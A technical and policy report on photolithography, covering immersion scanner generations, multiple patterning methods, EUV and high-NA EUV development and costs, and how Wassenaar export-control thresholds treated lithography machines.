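| XT:1900i | 2007 | 1.35 | 4.6 | 131 |
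| XT:1950i | 2008 | 1.35 | 3.5 | 148 |
| NXT:1950i | 2009 | 1.35 | 2.5 | 200 |
| NXT:1965Ci | about 2013 | 1.35 | 2.5 | about 250 |
| NXT:1970Ci | about 2013 | 1.35 | about 2 | 250 |
| NXT:1980Di | 2015 | 1.35 | 1.6 | 275 |
| NXT:2000i | 2018 | 1.35 | 1.4 | 275 |
| NXT:2050i | 2020 | 1.35 | 1.0 | 295 |
| NXT:2100i | 2022 | 1.35 | 0.9 | 295 |
| NXT:2150i | 2024 | 1.35 | below 0.9 | about 310 |

Numerical aperture (NA) reached its final value in 2007, and ASML (2008) described the 38 nm resolution of the XT:1950i as the limit of single exposure. Since then, overlay has improved about fivefold and speed has more than doubled. Nikon's scanners developed similarly. Its second production scanner, the NSR-S610C, had an NA of 1.30, and Nikon designed its successor, the NSR-S620, for double patterning (Nikon, 2008).

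The biggest redesign was the NXT platform of 2008. Its wafer stages float on magnetic fields, so they can accelerate faster. Older scanners tracked the stage with long laser beams through air, and small changes in the air's temperature and pressure disturbed the measurement. The NXT machines measure the stage's position from a finely ruled plate at close range, which ASML (2008) claimed improved control of that position by 50%. According to Levenson (2008), a trade editor, the lens had the same aperture as in earlier models, and ASML designed the machine to expose critical layers twice.

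Recent improvements have come from many small corrections, such as those Raaijmakers (2021) describes in the NXT:2050i. The scanner processes 295 wafers an hour, or about one every 12 seconds, yet it measures 55 alignment marks on each, compared with 28 on the NXT:2000i. The extra marks show more accurately how earlier processing has distorted the wafer. The scanner also corrects for the pellicle, which bends in the air as the mask accelerates. This bending shifts the image by 0.5 to 1 nm, and a computer model predicts it to within 0.1 to 0.2 nm.

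Raaijmakers also explains the dedicated chuck test. The scanner prints a grid of 49 marks in each exposure field, then prints a second layer of marks on the same wafer. Its alignment sensor compares the positions of the two sets. The result shows the scanner's best performance, because the test leaves out errors that etching, polishing and other machines would add in a real fab.

Even so, published figures for a single model can vary. When ASML (2015) shipped the first NXT:1980Di, it reported a dedicated chuck overlay of 1.2 nm, demonstrated on a good machine. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* specifies 1.6 nm or better, which every machine must meet. The 1.5 nm limit in later export rules falls between the two. Raaijmakers gives the NXT:1950i an overlay of 3 nm and a throughput of 175 wafers an hour, both worse than ASML's launch figures.

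Overlay errors between different machines have also fallen. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci* specifies 4.5 nm for matched machines, 1.8 times the dedicated chuck figure. The matched figure is 2.5 nm for the NXT:1980Di, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* gives 1.3 nm, about 1.4 times the single-machine value. Graphien's rule that matching nearly doubles the error fits the older model better than the newer ones. A fab with old scanners therefore has more to gain from keeping each wafer on one machine.

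A model number does not permanently fix a scanner's performance either. ASML offered upgrades at the customer's site that brought any NXT:1970Ci to the level of an NXT:1980Di, and ASML's *DUV lithography systems* says that upgrade packages can bring any NXT machine up to the latest technology. ASML also still develops the 1980 line. The current version, described in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, exposes 330 wafers an hour, more than any model in the table, with the same matched overlay as the 2015 version.

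### Printing one layer with two masks

Better overlay became important because chipmakers had begun to build single layers from several exposures. An immersion scanner can print a pitch of 76 nm at best, and from the 22 and 20 nm nodes onwards, many chipmakers needed a smaller wire pitch.

The most direct method is litho-etch-litho-etch, or LELE. Designers split the layer between two masks, each with every second line, so the lines on each mask are twice as far apart. The fab first deposits a hard mask, a thin layer of tougher material, over the film it wants to pattern. It prints the first set of lines, etches them into the hard mask and strips the resist. Then it coats the wafer with resist again, prints the second set in the gaps and etches that into the same hard mask. A last etch transfers the combined pattern into the film below. Derbyshire, a trade journalist, calls this the easiest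 form of double patterning to explain and stresses that it places extreme demands on the scanner.

The first etch has to come before the second exposure. If the same resist received both exposures, the doses would add, and two sets of stripes offset by half a period would give a nearly uniform dose.

In LELE, overlay error makes the spacing between lines uneven. If the finished lines are meant to be 20 nm wide with 20 nm gaps, a second exposure that lands 3 nm to one side makes the gaps alternate between 17 and 23 nm. Wires that are too close together can short-circuit, and even if they do not, they slow each other's signals.

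Some layouts also cannot be split across two masks. Any two shapes closer together than the scanner can resolve must go on different masks. If three shapes are all that close to one another, the designer has to move one of them or the fab has to add a third mask. According to New Electronics' *Under exposure*, a third round of printing and etching extended the method to the 10 nm node but not to 7 nm.

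### Self-aligned double and quadruple patterning

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) makes the extra lines with deposition and etching, so the fab does not have to align a second set of lines with the first. For lines at a 40 nm pitch, it works like this:

1. The scanner prints lines 40 nm wide at a pitch of 80 nm. An etch trims them to 20 nm. These lines are temporary and go by the name of cores or mandrels.
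2. A deposition tool covers the cores with an even film 20 nm thick, on their sides as well as their tops.
3. An etch that works only straight down removes the film from all flat surfaces. It leaves a thin wall, called a spacer, on each side of every core.
4. A different chemistry removes the cores and leaves the spacers standing. There are two spacers for each core, each 20 nm wide, at a pitch of 40 nm.
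5. The fab uses the spacers as a stencil and etches their pattern into the layer below.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) runs through the sequence twice, using the first set of spacers as cores for the second. To make lines at a 28 nm pitch, the scanner prints lines 56 nm wide at a 112 nm pitch, and an etch trims them to 42 nm. A 14 nm film on the sides of these lines then forms spacers at a 56 nm pitch. A second 14 nm film on the sides of those spacers forms lines 14 nm wide at a 28 nm pitch.

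*First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL*, a paper from the Belgian chip research centre imec, describes making the lines with one lithography step followed by deposition and etching. SemiAnalysis describes this method as four layers of lithography that a fab has to align, which is wrong for the lines. imec printed the original lines for a 5 nm class wiring layer on an NXT:1970i.

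The positions of the lines now depend mainly on film thickness, which deposition tools control to a fraction of a nanometre. Errors in core width still make the gaps between lines uneven. If the cores in the 40 nm example come out 22 nm wide instead of 20, the gaps alternate between 22 and 18 nm. Lithographers call this pitch walking, and it is harder to control in quadruple patterning because the errors from two rounds combine.

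### Cutting the lines

Spacers form all the way round each core, including its ends, so they make long closed loops. The fab therefore uses more masks to cut the loops into separate wires or to block parts of the pattern before the final etch. Self-aligned patterning takes one main exposure for the lines plus one or more cut exposures, and the cuts must still align with the lines.

An ideal cut is one pitch wide, so that it covers one line and reaches halfway across the gap on each side. It can shift by a quarter of the pitch before it leaves part of the line behind or damages the next one. This margin is 10 nm at a 40 nm pitch and 7 nm at a 28 nm pitch. Overlay error must be smaller than the full margin, because the cuts also vary in size and the lines are never exactly in place.

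Cuts less than about 76 nm apart cannot share a mask. At a 40 nm pitch, cuts on adjacent lines are 40 nm apart and cuts on every second line are 80 nm apart, so two cut masks can be enough. At a 28 nm pitch, cuts on every second line are 56 nm apart, so the fab needs at least three cut masks. Including the exposure for the lines, one layer takes three exposures at a 40 nm pitch and four at 28 nm. These are minimums for a dense pattern with freely placed cuts, since small cuts are harder to print than long lines. Fewer can be enough if the layout keeps its cuts far apart.

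### The arithmetic of pitch division

The pitch a scanner has to print is twice the final pitch for doubling and four times the final pitch for quadrupling. Half of the printed pitch goes into the resolution formula to determine whether the scanner can print it.

To make a 28 nm pitch by quadrupling, a scanner must print a pitch of 112 nm, or a half-pitch of 56 nm. At an NA of 1.35, k1 is 56 × 1.35 / 193, or 0.39. For a 40 nm pitch, the printed pitch is 160 nm, the half-pitch is 80 nm and k1 is 0.56. Both k1 values are well above the floor of 0.25 and the working minimum of about 0.27.

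| Final pitch (nm) | Half-pitch to print when doubling (nm) | k1 | Half-pitch to print when quadrupling (nm) | k1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (TSMC 16 nm node) | 64 | 0.45 | 128 | 0.90 |
| 40 (TSMC 7 nm node) | 40 | 0.28 | 80 | 0.56 |
| 28 (TSMC 5 nm node) | 28 | 0.20 | 56 | 0.39 |

Self-aligned doubling works comfortably at a 64 nm pitch, is barely possible at 40 nm and is impossible at 28 nm. Litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE) with two masks gives the same figures because each mask also carries half the lines.

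Since a scanner's best half-pitch is 38 nm, doubling can reach a final pitch of 38 nm and quadrupling a final pitch of 19 nm. An immersion scanner can therefore produce plain parallel lines finer than those of TSMC's 5 nm node. In practice, the limits are the number of cuts, how accurately the fab can place them, and the cost.

### What the extra steps cost

Extra scanner time is the easiest drawback of multiple patterning to measure. Levenson put the XT:1950i's throughput at 148 wafers an hour for single exposures and about 70 for double patterning. According to Graphien, a handful of critical layers at the 7 nm node needed three to four passes each, more than chipmakers had attempted before with immersion. Even an NXT:1980Di completes only 69 to 92 wafers an hour on such a layer.

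EUV replaces these passes with one, but on a much more expensive machine. At ASML's average prices for 2025, and at 220 wafers an hour for EUV and 295 for immersion, an EUV exposure costs about four times as much in scanner investment as an immersion exposure. The EUV average includes the more expensive high-NA machines, and with Tom's Hardware's price for the main model alone, the ratio falls to just under three. On scanner cost alone, EUV therefore roughly breaks even with immersion on a layer that needs three or four passes.

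The comparison favoured immersion more strongly in 2018. The target for EUV machines was then 125 wafers an hour (Merritt, 2018, *EUV, 7nm Road Maps Detailed*). At that speed and the same prices, one EUV exposure would have cost about as much as four and a half to seven immersion exposures.

Most of EUV's savings come from avoiding steps other than exposure. Each extra exposure needs its own mask, resist coating, development, measurement and etch, and each spacer round adds a deposition and at least two etches. These steps occupy other machines and lengthen the time a wafer spends in the fab. They also lower yield, the share of chips that work, because any step can introduce a defect. If each added step ruined one chip in a thousand, 100 added steps would ruin nearly 10% of the chips.

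Multiple patterning also restricts chip designers. Self-aligned lines run in one direction, and the spacer film gives them all the same width. A wire that has to turn must move up to another layer, which takes space. ASML argued in slides from 2013 that such restrictions would limit the reduction in chip area at the 10 nm node to about 25% with immersion, compared with 50% with EUV. ASML was trying to sell EUV machines at the time, although it took the figures from the chip designer Arm. It also said in the slides that triple patterning left no workable margin for error at that node, but chipmakers brought 10 nm class chips into production with immersion scanners a few years later.

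### The first 7 nm process, without EUV

TSMC began volume production of its first 7 nm process in 2018, using immersion scanners for all the critical layers. Graphien places the release in 2019, but phones with TSMC's 7 nm processors were on sale in autumn 2018. EUV was nearly ready by then. Merritt reported in January 2018 that the main components needed to use EUV at 7 nm were in place and that ASML had shipped 10 EUV machines in 2017, too few for a process TSMC planned to run at high volume.

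SemiAnalysis says that TSMC used quadruple patterning. The fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors, needed it because their pitch at TSMC's 7 nm node was about 30 nm. With quadrupling, the scanner has to print a half-pitch of only 60 nm, which is easy at a k1 of 0.42. The tightest wires did not strictly need quadrupling, because double patterning can just reach their 40 nm pitch.

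Intel's rival process, which it called 10 nm, had a minimum metal pitch of 36 nm, only 4 nm tighter than TSMC's. That small difference ruled out double patterning, which would have required a k1 of 0.25, the physical limit, so Intel had to use quadruple patterning for its wires too. Intel planned volume production for 2016 but did not reach it until 2019, and it blamed much of the delay on the difficulty of multiple patterning. The process also introduced new metals and other changes, so the tighter pitch was probably only part of the cause.

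TSMC did not need the newest immersion scanners either. The NXT:2000i reached customers only in 2018, when the process was already entering production, so TSMC must have developed the process on the NXT:1980Di and older models. ASML had intended the NXT:1980Di for that use from the start, and its engineers presented the machine in a 2016 conference paper, *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes* (de Graaf, Weichselbaum et al.).

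## EUV, from the research of the 1990s to the high-NA tools of 2026

In 2019 TSMC began replacing some of the immersion exposures in its 7 nm process with EUV, ten years later than the industry had once planned. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so one exposure can print patterns that need three or four on an immersion scanner. But glass and air absorb this light, so engineers had to develop new light sources, optics, masks and resists.

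### From tin droplet to wafer

No lamp or practical laser emits enough light at 13.5 nm, so the machine produces it from molten tin. A generator shoots 50,000 tin droplets a second, each about 30 micrometres across, through a vacuum chamber. A carbon dioxide laser hits each droplet with a weak pulse that flattens it into a disc, then with a stronger pulse that turns the disc into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose many of their electrons. The plasma emits light in all directions, much of it close to 13.5 nm. A large curved mirror collects part of that light and focuses it into the scanner, while a flow of hydrogen keeps most of the tin debris off the mirror. The laser delivers more than 20 kilowatts, but the source produces only a few hundred watts of usable EUV light.

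A few millimetres of air would absorb nearly all of the EUV light, so its entire path runs through a vacuum with a trace of hydrogen. Wafers and masks enter through airlocks.

Plain metal mirrors reflect almost no EUV light unless it strikes at a very shallow angle, so EUV mirrors are coated with 40 to 50 pairs of molybdenum and silicon films. Each pair is about 7 nm thick, half the wavelength, so the faint reflections from all the boundaries leave in step and reinforce one another. Good mirrors reflect about 70% of the light and absorb the rest as heat.

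The mirrors must also be extremely smooth. A common rule in optics allows a total error of a fourteenth of the wavelength before an image visibly degrades, which is about 1 nm for EUV. Six mirrors project the mask's pattern onto the wafer, and reflection doubles the effect of any bump. If the errors are independent, each mirror can deviate from its ideal shape by only about 0.2 nm on average. TrendForce describes the accuracy of Zeiss's EUV optics as finer than the diameter of a silicon atom, which is also about 0.2 nm.

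The mask is another multilayer mirror, with a patterned film on top that absorbs light where the wafer should stay dark. Light strikes the mask about 6 degrees off the vertical so that the reflected beam can leave by a different path. A bump of a nanometre or two under the films can spoil the reflection and print a defect in every exposure, and fabs cannot simply polish it away. Light also crosses the mask's pellicle twice, on the way in and on the way out. A current pellicle transmits just over 90% of the light, according to Tom's Hardware, so nearly a fifth is lost over two crossings. Carbon nanotube pellicles that transmit 97% would reduce this loss to about 6%.

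### Why weak light delayed EUV

Counting the mask, the light bounces off about ten mirrors inside the scanner. If each mirror reflects 70%, the share that reaches the wafer is:

**0.7¹⁰ = 0.028, or 2.8%**

Small gains in reflectivity are therefore valuable. Mirrors that reflect 70% instead of 68% deliver a third more light after ten bounces.

A fairly sensitive resist needs about 20 millijoules of light per square centimetre, or 14 joules for a whole 300 mm wafer. Around 2011, EUV sources supplied the scanner with roughly 10 watts, and the mirrors passed on less than 0.3 watts. At that rate, the exposure alone would take 50 seconds per wafer. Gas, filters and beam shaping absorbed more light, and the machines of the time managed fewer than ten wafers an hour, while immersion scanners were already exposing about 200.

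Raising the laser power helped, but it also threw more tin at the collecting mirror. Flattening each tin droplet with an earlier pulse helped a great deal, because a thin disc turns far more of the main pulse into EUV light than a round droplet does. In 2017 the sources reached 250 watts, the level ASML needed for its target of 125 wafers an hour.

Chipmakers also need strong sources because each EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as an ArF photon, so the same dose contains a fourteenth as many. At 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 8,000 photons hit a contact hole 20 nm square, and the resist absorbs perhaps a fifth of them. The number absorbed typically varies by about 2.5% from hole to hole, but on a chip with billions of contacts, a few will receive about 15% too little light and may not open. A higher dose reduces the variation but slows the scanner unless the source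 is stronger.

### From the laboratory to volume production

*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented early EUV results in 1986 to an audience that doubted them. American laboratories took up the idea soon afterwards. Researchers originally called the technique soft X-ray projection lithography, but in 1993 they adopted the name "extreme ultraviolet", partly to distance it from an older X-ray method that was failing.

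The US Department of Energy stopped funding its national EUV programme a few years later, and in 1997 Intel led the creation of a consortium, EUV LLC, to continue the work. Its members committed $250 million to three national laboratories, and Intel agreed to cover all of the laboratories' EUV research costs. The same year, a task force of the American industry consortium SEMATECH ranked EUV fourth among the candidates for the next generation of lithography. ASML joined EUV LLC in 1999. The consortium built a prototype and closed in 2004, with problems with the source, the masks and the lifetime of the mirrors still unsolved.

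ASML shipped two demonstration tools in 2006, one to imec and one to a college in New York State. The college made the first EUV test chips in 2008. A pre-production machine went to Samsung in 2010 for $120 million. In 2001, toolmakers had been quoting $15 million to $20 million.

By 2012 ASML needed money to finish the work, so it sold shares to its largest customers. Intel committed $4 billion and Samsung and TSMC about $1 billion each, to buy the shares and fund research. ASML then offered $2.5 billion for Cymer, the American company that was developing the light source. ASML shipped the first production model of its NXE series in 2013, but it dates its first system for high-volume manufacturing to 2018.

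Samsung announced in October 2018 that it had begun producing 7 nm chips with EUV. TSMC followed in 2019 with a second version of its 7 nm process. VerWey dates the first EUV products from both companies to 2019, which is consistent with Samsung's 2018 start because a wafer spends months in the fab and the finished chip then has to go into a device.

Speed has continued to improve. The NXE:3600D exposes 160 wafers an hour and its successor, the NXE:3800E, at least 220. The next model, due in early 2027, should reach 260. ASML says the energy used per wafer pass has fallen by 57% since 2018.

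### The layers EUV took over

TSMC does not publish a list of its EUV layers. Industry estimates give roughly this picture:

| TSMC process | Volume production | EUV layers | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm, second version | 2019 | about 4 | A few of the hardest contacts, cuts and wires |
| 5 nm | 2020 | about 14 | Cuts in fins and gates, contacts, lowest wires |
| 3 nm | late 2022 | about 20 to 25 | The same, plus more of the lower wiring |

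Contacts and cuts were obvious candidates, because immersion needs several masks for a dense pattern of them and EUV can print it with one.

EUV also has a single-exposure limit, a practical half-pitch of 13 nm, which gives a pitch of 26 nm. *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026) reproduces an imec roadmap in which the tightest metal pitch shrinks from about 40 nm at the 7 nm node to about 21 nm at the 2 nm node. A single exposure at a 21 nm pitch would need a k1 of 0.26, just above the physical minimum, so chipmakers again need multiple patterning for the tightest layers, this time with EUV.

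ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip needs nine EUV lithography steps where immersion would need 34. That ratio of almost four to one fits the three to four passes that critical layers took in TSMC's first 7 nm process. Still, the saving of 25 steps is probably near the upper end. When Samsung launched its 7 nm process, it put the saving at about 20% of all masks, which would be 16 out of 80.

Fabs commonly allow a day to a day and a half for each masked layer, including coating, etching and waiting time. Avoiding 16 to 25 passes could therefore shorten production by roughly two to five weeks. Shorter production also helps yield indirectly, because engineers find out sooner whether a change to a process step worked.

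### Do chips below 7 nm require EUV?

TrendForce argues persuasively, on grounds of cost and yield, that EUV is a "critical requirement" below 7 nm. EUV is not physically necessary there, because immersion lithography with quadruple patterning can make plain lines at a 19 nm pitch, finer than the 21 nm pitch of the 2 nm node. Cuts and contacts are harder. At a 21 nm pitch, the fab would need four cut masks for a dense layer and would have to place each cut within about 5 nm.

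Suppose a fab makes 50,000 wafers a month at the 5 nm node, with 14 layers that each need either one EUV exposure or four immersion exposures. Running nonstop at their rated speeds, four or five EUV scanners or about 13 immersion scanners could do the work. Either set would cost about €1 billion at ASML's average 2025 prices, so scanner cost alone gives little reason to choose one method over the other.

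The other factors favour EUV. The immersion fab needs 42 more passes on every wafer. If each added pass ruined only 1% of the chips, together they would ruin about a third, though a fab can lower that rate with practice.

Chipmakers' choices point the same way. TSMC, Samsung and Intel could buy as many immersion scanners as they liked, yet none introduced a 5 nm class process without EUV. Cutress attributes years of delay at Intel to its caution about EUV during the 10 nm generation, though that process had other problems. Memory is a partial exception. Micron, one of the three largest makers of DRAM (the main working memory of computers), produced several advanced generations without EUV and adopted it only in 2025, years after Samsung and SK hynix.

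A company that competes on price and sells in large volumes needs EUV from about the 5 nm node. A company can manage without EUV for longer if its government covers the losses or its customers cannot buy elsewhere. Immersion lithography reaches its physical limit later, when pitches fall below 19 nm and each printed line would have to be turned into more than four.

### High-NA EUV in late 2026

High-NA machines, which ASML sells as its EXE series, raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 and cut the practical half-pitch from 13 to 8 nm. With the fourfold reduction used in older machines, the larger aperture would spread light at the mask up to 8 degrees to either side of the beam's centre line, compared with about 5 degrees before. Because the beam arrives only 6 degrees off the vertical, the incoming and reflected light would overlap. Zeiss solved this by shrinking the pattern eightfold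 in the direction of the overlap and fourfold in the other, which narrows the cone of light to about 4 degrees in the eightfold direction.

With a standard mask, high-NA tools expose a field of only 26 × 16.5 mm on the wafer, half the usual area. AI accelerators often come close to the full field of 858 mm², so a chipmaker has to print such a chip in two halves and join them, a technique called stitching. The current model, the EXE:5200B, exposes 175 wafers an hour without stitching and 135 with it. Most reports put its price at about $380 million, though Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026) gives up to $400 million.

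Intel is the only company known to use high-NA EUV in volume production. In July 2026 it was using the technology to print certain layers of some Panther Lake laptop processors, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). ASML had expected volume use to begin in 2027. Intel designed the process, called 18A, for ordinary EUV and has qualified the same layers on both types of machine, so the process does not depend on high-NA tools. ASML reports matching yields. Intel is using 18A to gain experience before its 14A process, for which it plans to use high-NA EUV in 2028. *Intel Sets Chipmaking Milestone With First High NA EUV Tool* (Killian, 2025) gave an earlier date for 14A, the first half of 2027, which probably meant early trial production.

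By September 2026, ten high-NA systems were running at four customers and three more were being shipped or installed, according to TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026). Together they had exposed 1.35 million wafers, up from about 400,000 at the end of 2025. Intel exposed more than a million of them, though ASML (2026) includes machine tests and research in that total. Tom's Hardware reports that the machines are available almost 90% of the time.

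| Chipmaker | Use of high-NA EUV in autumn 2026 | Announced plans |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Volume production of some 18A layers | 14A process in 2028 |
| Samsung | Development | DRAM by 2028, logic around 2030 |
| SK hynix | Development on a machine installed in 2025 | Future DRAM |
| TSMC | Evaluation | Volume production from 2030 |

In September, ASML (2026) announced that TSMC would adopt high-NA machines from 2030, and on the same day it announced Samsung's plan for DRAM. Earlier in 2026, TSMC had called the machines too expensive, as both Techzine's *ASML expects first High NA EUV based chips within a few months* and Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* report. TSMC has not really changed its mind about cost, since it had ruled out high-NA only for its 1.6 nm and 1.4 nm processes, which come earlier.

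TSMC's caution makes sense given the prices. A high-NA machine costs a little over twice as much as an NXE:3800E and is slower, so each exposure costs about 2.7 times as much in scanner investment. Cutress cites a similar estimate of 2.5 times, from SemiAnalysis's analysis of work at IBM. An older EUV machine can expose the layer twice for less, and with double patterning it can reach a finer pitch than a single high-NA exposure. High-NA EUV becomes attractive when it replaces three exposures. For a large chip that needs stitching, the cost ratio rises to about 3.4, so even three ordinary exposures may be cheaper before counting the extra masks and etches.

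Larger masks would remove the need for stitching. ASML, TSMC, Samsung and Intel support a move from 6-inch to 12-inch masks, which Ars Technica says could raise output by 40%. They aim for a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033. Mask makers will have to replace much of their equipment, so chipmakers will be stitching large chips for several more years.

### Why only ASML makes these machines

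Nikon and Canon worked on EUV, but the US government kept them out of EUV LLC. American chipmakers were then competing fiercely with Japanese ones, and officials did not want research from national laboratories to help Japan's toolmakers. ASML gained admission by promising to build a factory in the United States, buy 55% of the components for its EUV systems from American suppliers and share its European research. VerWey quotes the consortium's former head, who blamed the exclusion of Japanese suppliers for the lack of competition in EUV.

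Exclusion only partly explains why Japan's toolmakers dropped out of EUV. Japan had its own EUV programmes, but Nikon also spent years on a rival electron-based technology, which it gave up only in 2005. Canon left EUV by 2009 and Nikon in 2011, as the costs kept rising. By 2012, when ASML's customers gave it the money to carry on, it was the only possible supplier.

ASML makes only about 15% of an EUV machine itself. More than 5,000 companies supply the rest, and three parts are especially hard to obtain elsewhere:

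- Zeiss makes the mirrors in Germany, exclusively for ASML. In 2016 ASML paid €1 billion for 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that produces them.
- Trumpf, also German, makes the carbon dioxide laser.
- Cymer, in San Diego, develops the tin source, and ASML has owned it since 2013.

A newcomer would have to replace all three and then make them work together for months at a time. TrendForce considers production experience the hardest part to copy, because ASML learns from millions of wafers in its customers' fabs and uses the data to improve the next model. A new maker of i-line or KrF tools can start with undemanding chips, but EUV machines have few uses outside the most advanced fabs, which have little reason to risk their wafers on an unproven machine.

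ASML is the only company that makes EUV scanners, but a fab also needs mask blanks, resists and mask inspection tools to use one. Japanese companies are among the main suppliers of these.

ASML's 2025 sales included 44 ordinary EUV systems and four high-NA systems, up from 42 and two in 2024. It plans about 65 ordinary systems for 2026. It sold 16 EUV machines in the first quarter and 17 in the third. Tom's Hardware calculates that planned expansions would allow about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028, but ASML expects demand to exceed its output in both years. It has negotiated higher prices with its main customers, which will begin to affect its revenue in 2027. None of these machines go to China, because the Netherlands has withheld the export licence since 2019. Engineers in China are working on their own prototype.

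## Export controls up to 2021: the 45 nm limit and the block on EUV

In 2019 the Netherlands withheld an EUV machine from China under a control list that had covered such machines for years. The list did not cover immersion scanners. They print 38 nm features, which is below the list's 45 nm limit, but the list defines resolution by a formula that gives 50 nm for these scanners.

### The Wassenaar list and its two tests

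The list belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their exports of weapons and of dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. The group formed in 1996 to succeed CoCom, the Western export control committee of the Cold War. It had 42 members by 2018, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2018), the US government's official journal. Its members include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and Russia, but not China.

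Members change the list only by consensus, at a meeting each December. Each government then writes the changes into its own law and decides which licences to grant. In CoCom, any member could veto another's sale to the Soviet bloc, but Wassenaar members have no such veto. The list therefore only requires the exporter of a listed machine to ask its own government for a licence, which the government can always grant.

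Lithography machines come under entry 3B001.f.1, as the European and American versions number it. The text in the European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1* (2022) covers any stepper or scanner that meets either of two tests:

- its light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, or
- it can produce a pattern with a "minimum resolvable feature size" of 45 nm or less.

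A technical note fixes how to work out the second figure:

**minimum resolvable feature size = K × wavelength / NA, with K = 0.35**

This is the ordinary resolution formula with a constant, K, in place of k1. An official can calculate the result from a data sheet, and the manufacturer cannot dispute it. But K is the same for every machine, so the result does not reflect any progress in illumination, masks or resist.

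For an immersion scanner with an NA of 1.35, the sum is 0.35 × 193 / 1.35, or 50 nm, which is above the limit. The scanner's light is not shorter than 193 nm either, so it meets neither test and stays off the list. The other machine types come out as follows:

| Machine | NA | Feature size by the formula (nm) | Resolution in practice (nm) | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-line | 0.65 | 197 | 220 | No |
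| KrF | 0.80 | 109 | 110 | No |
| Dry ArF | 0.93 | 73 | 65 | No |
| ArF immersion | 1.35 | 50 | 38 | No |
| EUV | 0.33 | 14 | 13 | Yes |
| High-NA EUV | 0.55 | 9 | 8 | Yes |

The formula is nearly exact for KrF and EUV. It is least accurate for immersion, where it overstates the real figure by about 30% because engineers have reduced k1 to 0.27.

No scanner that uses water could have met the 45 nm limit. With 193 nm light and a K of 0.35, reaching 45 nm requires an NA of 1.50, but water limits the NA to 1.44. The limit therefore covered no scanner on the market that the wavelength test did not already cover. A K of 0.31 would have been low enough to include the best immersion scanners. Governments later chose 0.25, which gives those scanners a calculated resolution of 36 nm.

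### How the limit fell from 500 to 45 nm

The limit has fallen in steps, and each step relaxed the control because a lower limit covers fewer machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, published each change as it entered US law, five months to a year after the meeting.

In December 2002 the members lowered the limit from 500 to 350 nm, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *December 2002 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2003). K was then 0.7, a realistic value for machines of the 1980s. With that K, an i-line stepper with an NA of 0.65 has a calculated resolution of 393 nm, so the change took it off the list.

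Two years later the members also wanted to free some KrF machines from control. Lowering the limit to 180 nm would not have been enough, because the wavelength test still covered every machine using light shorter than 350 nm. They moved that test to 245 nm, just below the 248 nm of KrF light, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *December 2004 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2005) explains. They also cut K to 0.45, reasoning that most current machines already achieved a lower value.

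The cut in K to 0.45 meant that only KrF scanners with an NA below 0.62 left the list. With the old value of 0.7, the whole generation would have left, since even a scanner with an NA of 0.93 would have been rated at 187 nm. The same thing happened in December 2010. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2010 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2011) reports a new limit of 95 nm and a new K of 0.35, and the lower K kept the best KrF scanners on the list.

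Until then the list covered every ArF machine, including immersion scanners, because their 193 nm wavelength is shorter than the 245 nm limit. That limit was still in force in mid-2013, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2013) aligned a control on masks with it.

In December 2014 the members lowered the limit from 95 to 45 nm and moved the wavelength test from 245 to 193 nm. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) attributes the changes to advances in lithography and the shrinking feature size of militarily important chips. This time the members did not change K, and all ArF machines came off the list together.

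The last column of the table applies the formula to each version of the entry:

| Agreed in December | Wavelength shorter than (nm) | Feature size limit (nm) | K | Machines on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 350 | 350 | 0.70 | All KrF, ArF and EUV |
| 2004 | 245 | 180 | 0.45 | KrF from NA 0.62, all ArF and EUV |
| 2010 | 245 | 95 | 0.35 | KrF from NA 0.91, all ArF and EUV |
| 2014 | 193 | 45 | 0.35 | EUV |

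It is unclear whether the members meant to free immersion scanners. They clearly meant to free some ArF machines, because they set the wavelength test at exactly the wavelength of ArF light. But they would not have needed a second test if they had wanted to free all ArF machines. This suggests that freeing immersion scanners was an oversight, though the members may have kept the second test for future machines with larger apertures.

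After a machine was removed from the list, the Bureau of Industry and Security still required a licence to send it to countries that the United States designates as supporters of terrorism. Those countries include Iran and North Korea but not China.

### Were immersion scanners controlled in 2020?

Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, wrote that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands already controlled lithography machines capable of 45 nm but usually granted export licences, which they wanted governments to start refusing. Their definition of these machines includes immersion scanners, but they add in an endnote that the wording of the controls covers all EUV machines and misses "more advanced forms" of immersion equipment, which they call a loophole.

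The control text contradicts the main claim. From 2015 the US list covered no immersion scanners, and the EU text has the same two tests. The endnote is more accurate but too cautious, because the gap also included less advanced models, which were even further from the 45 nm limit. Nikon's first production scanner, with an NA of 1.07, works out to 63 nm. A table in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) correctly marks exports of EUV scanners to China as controlled and those of immersion scanners as not controlled.

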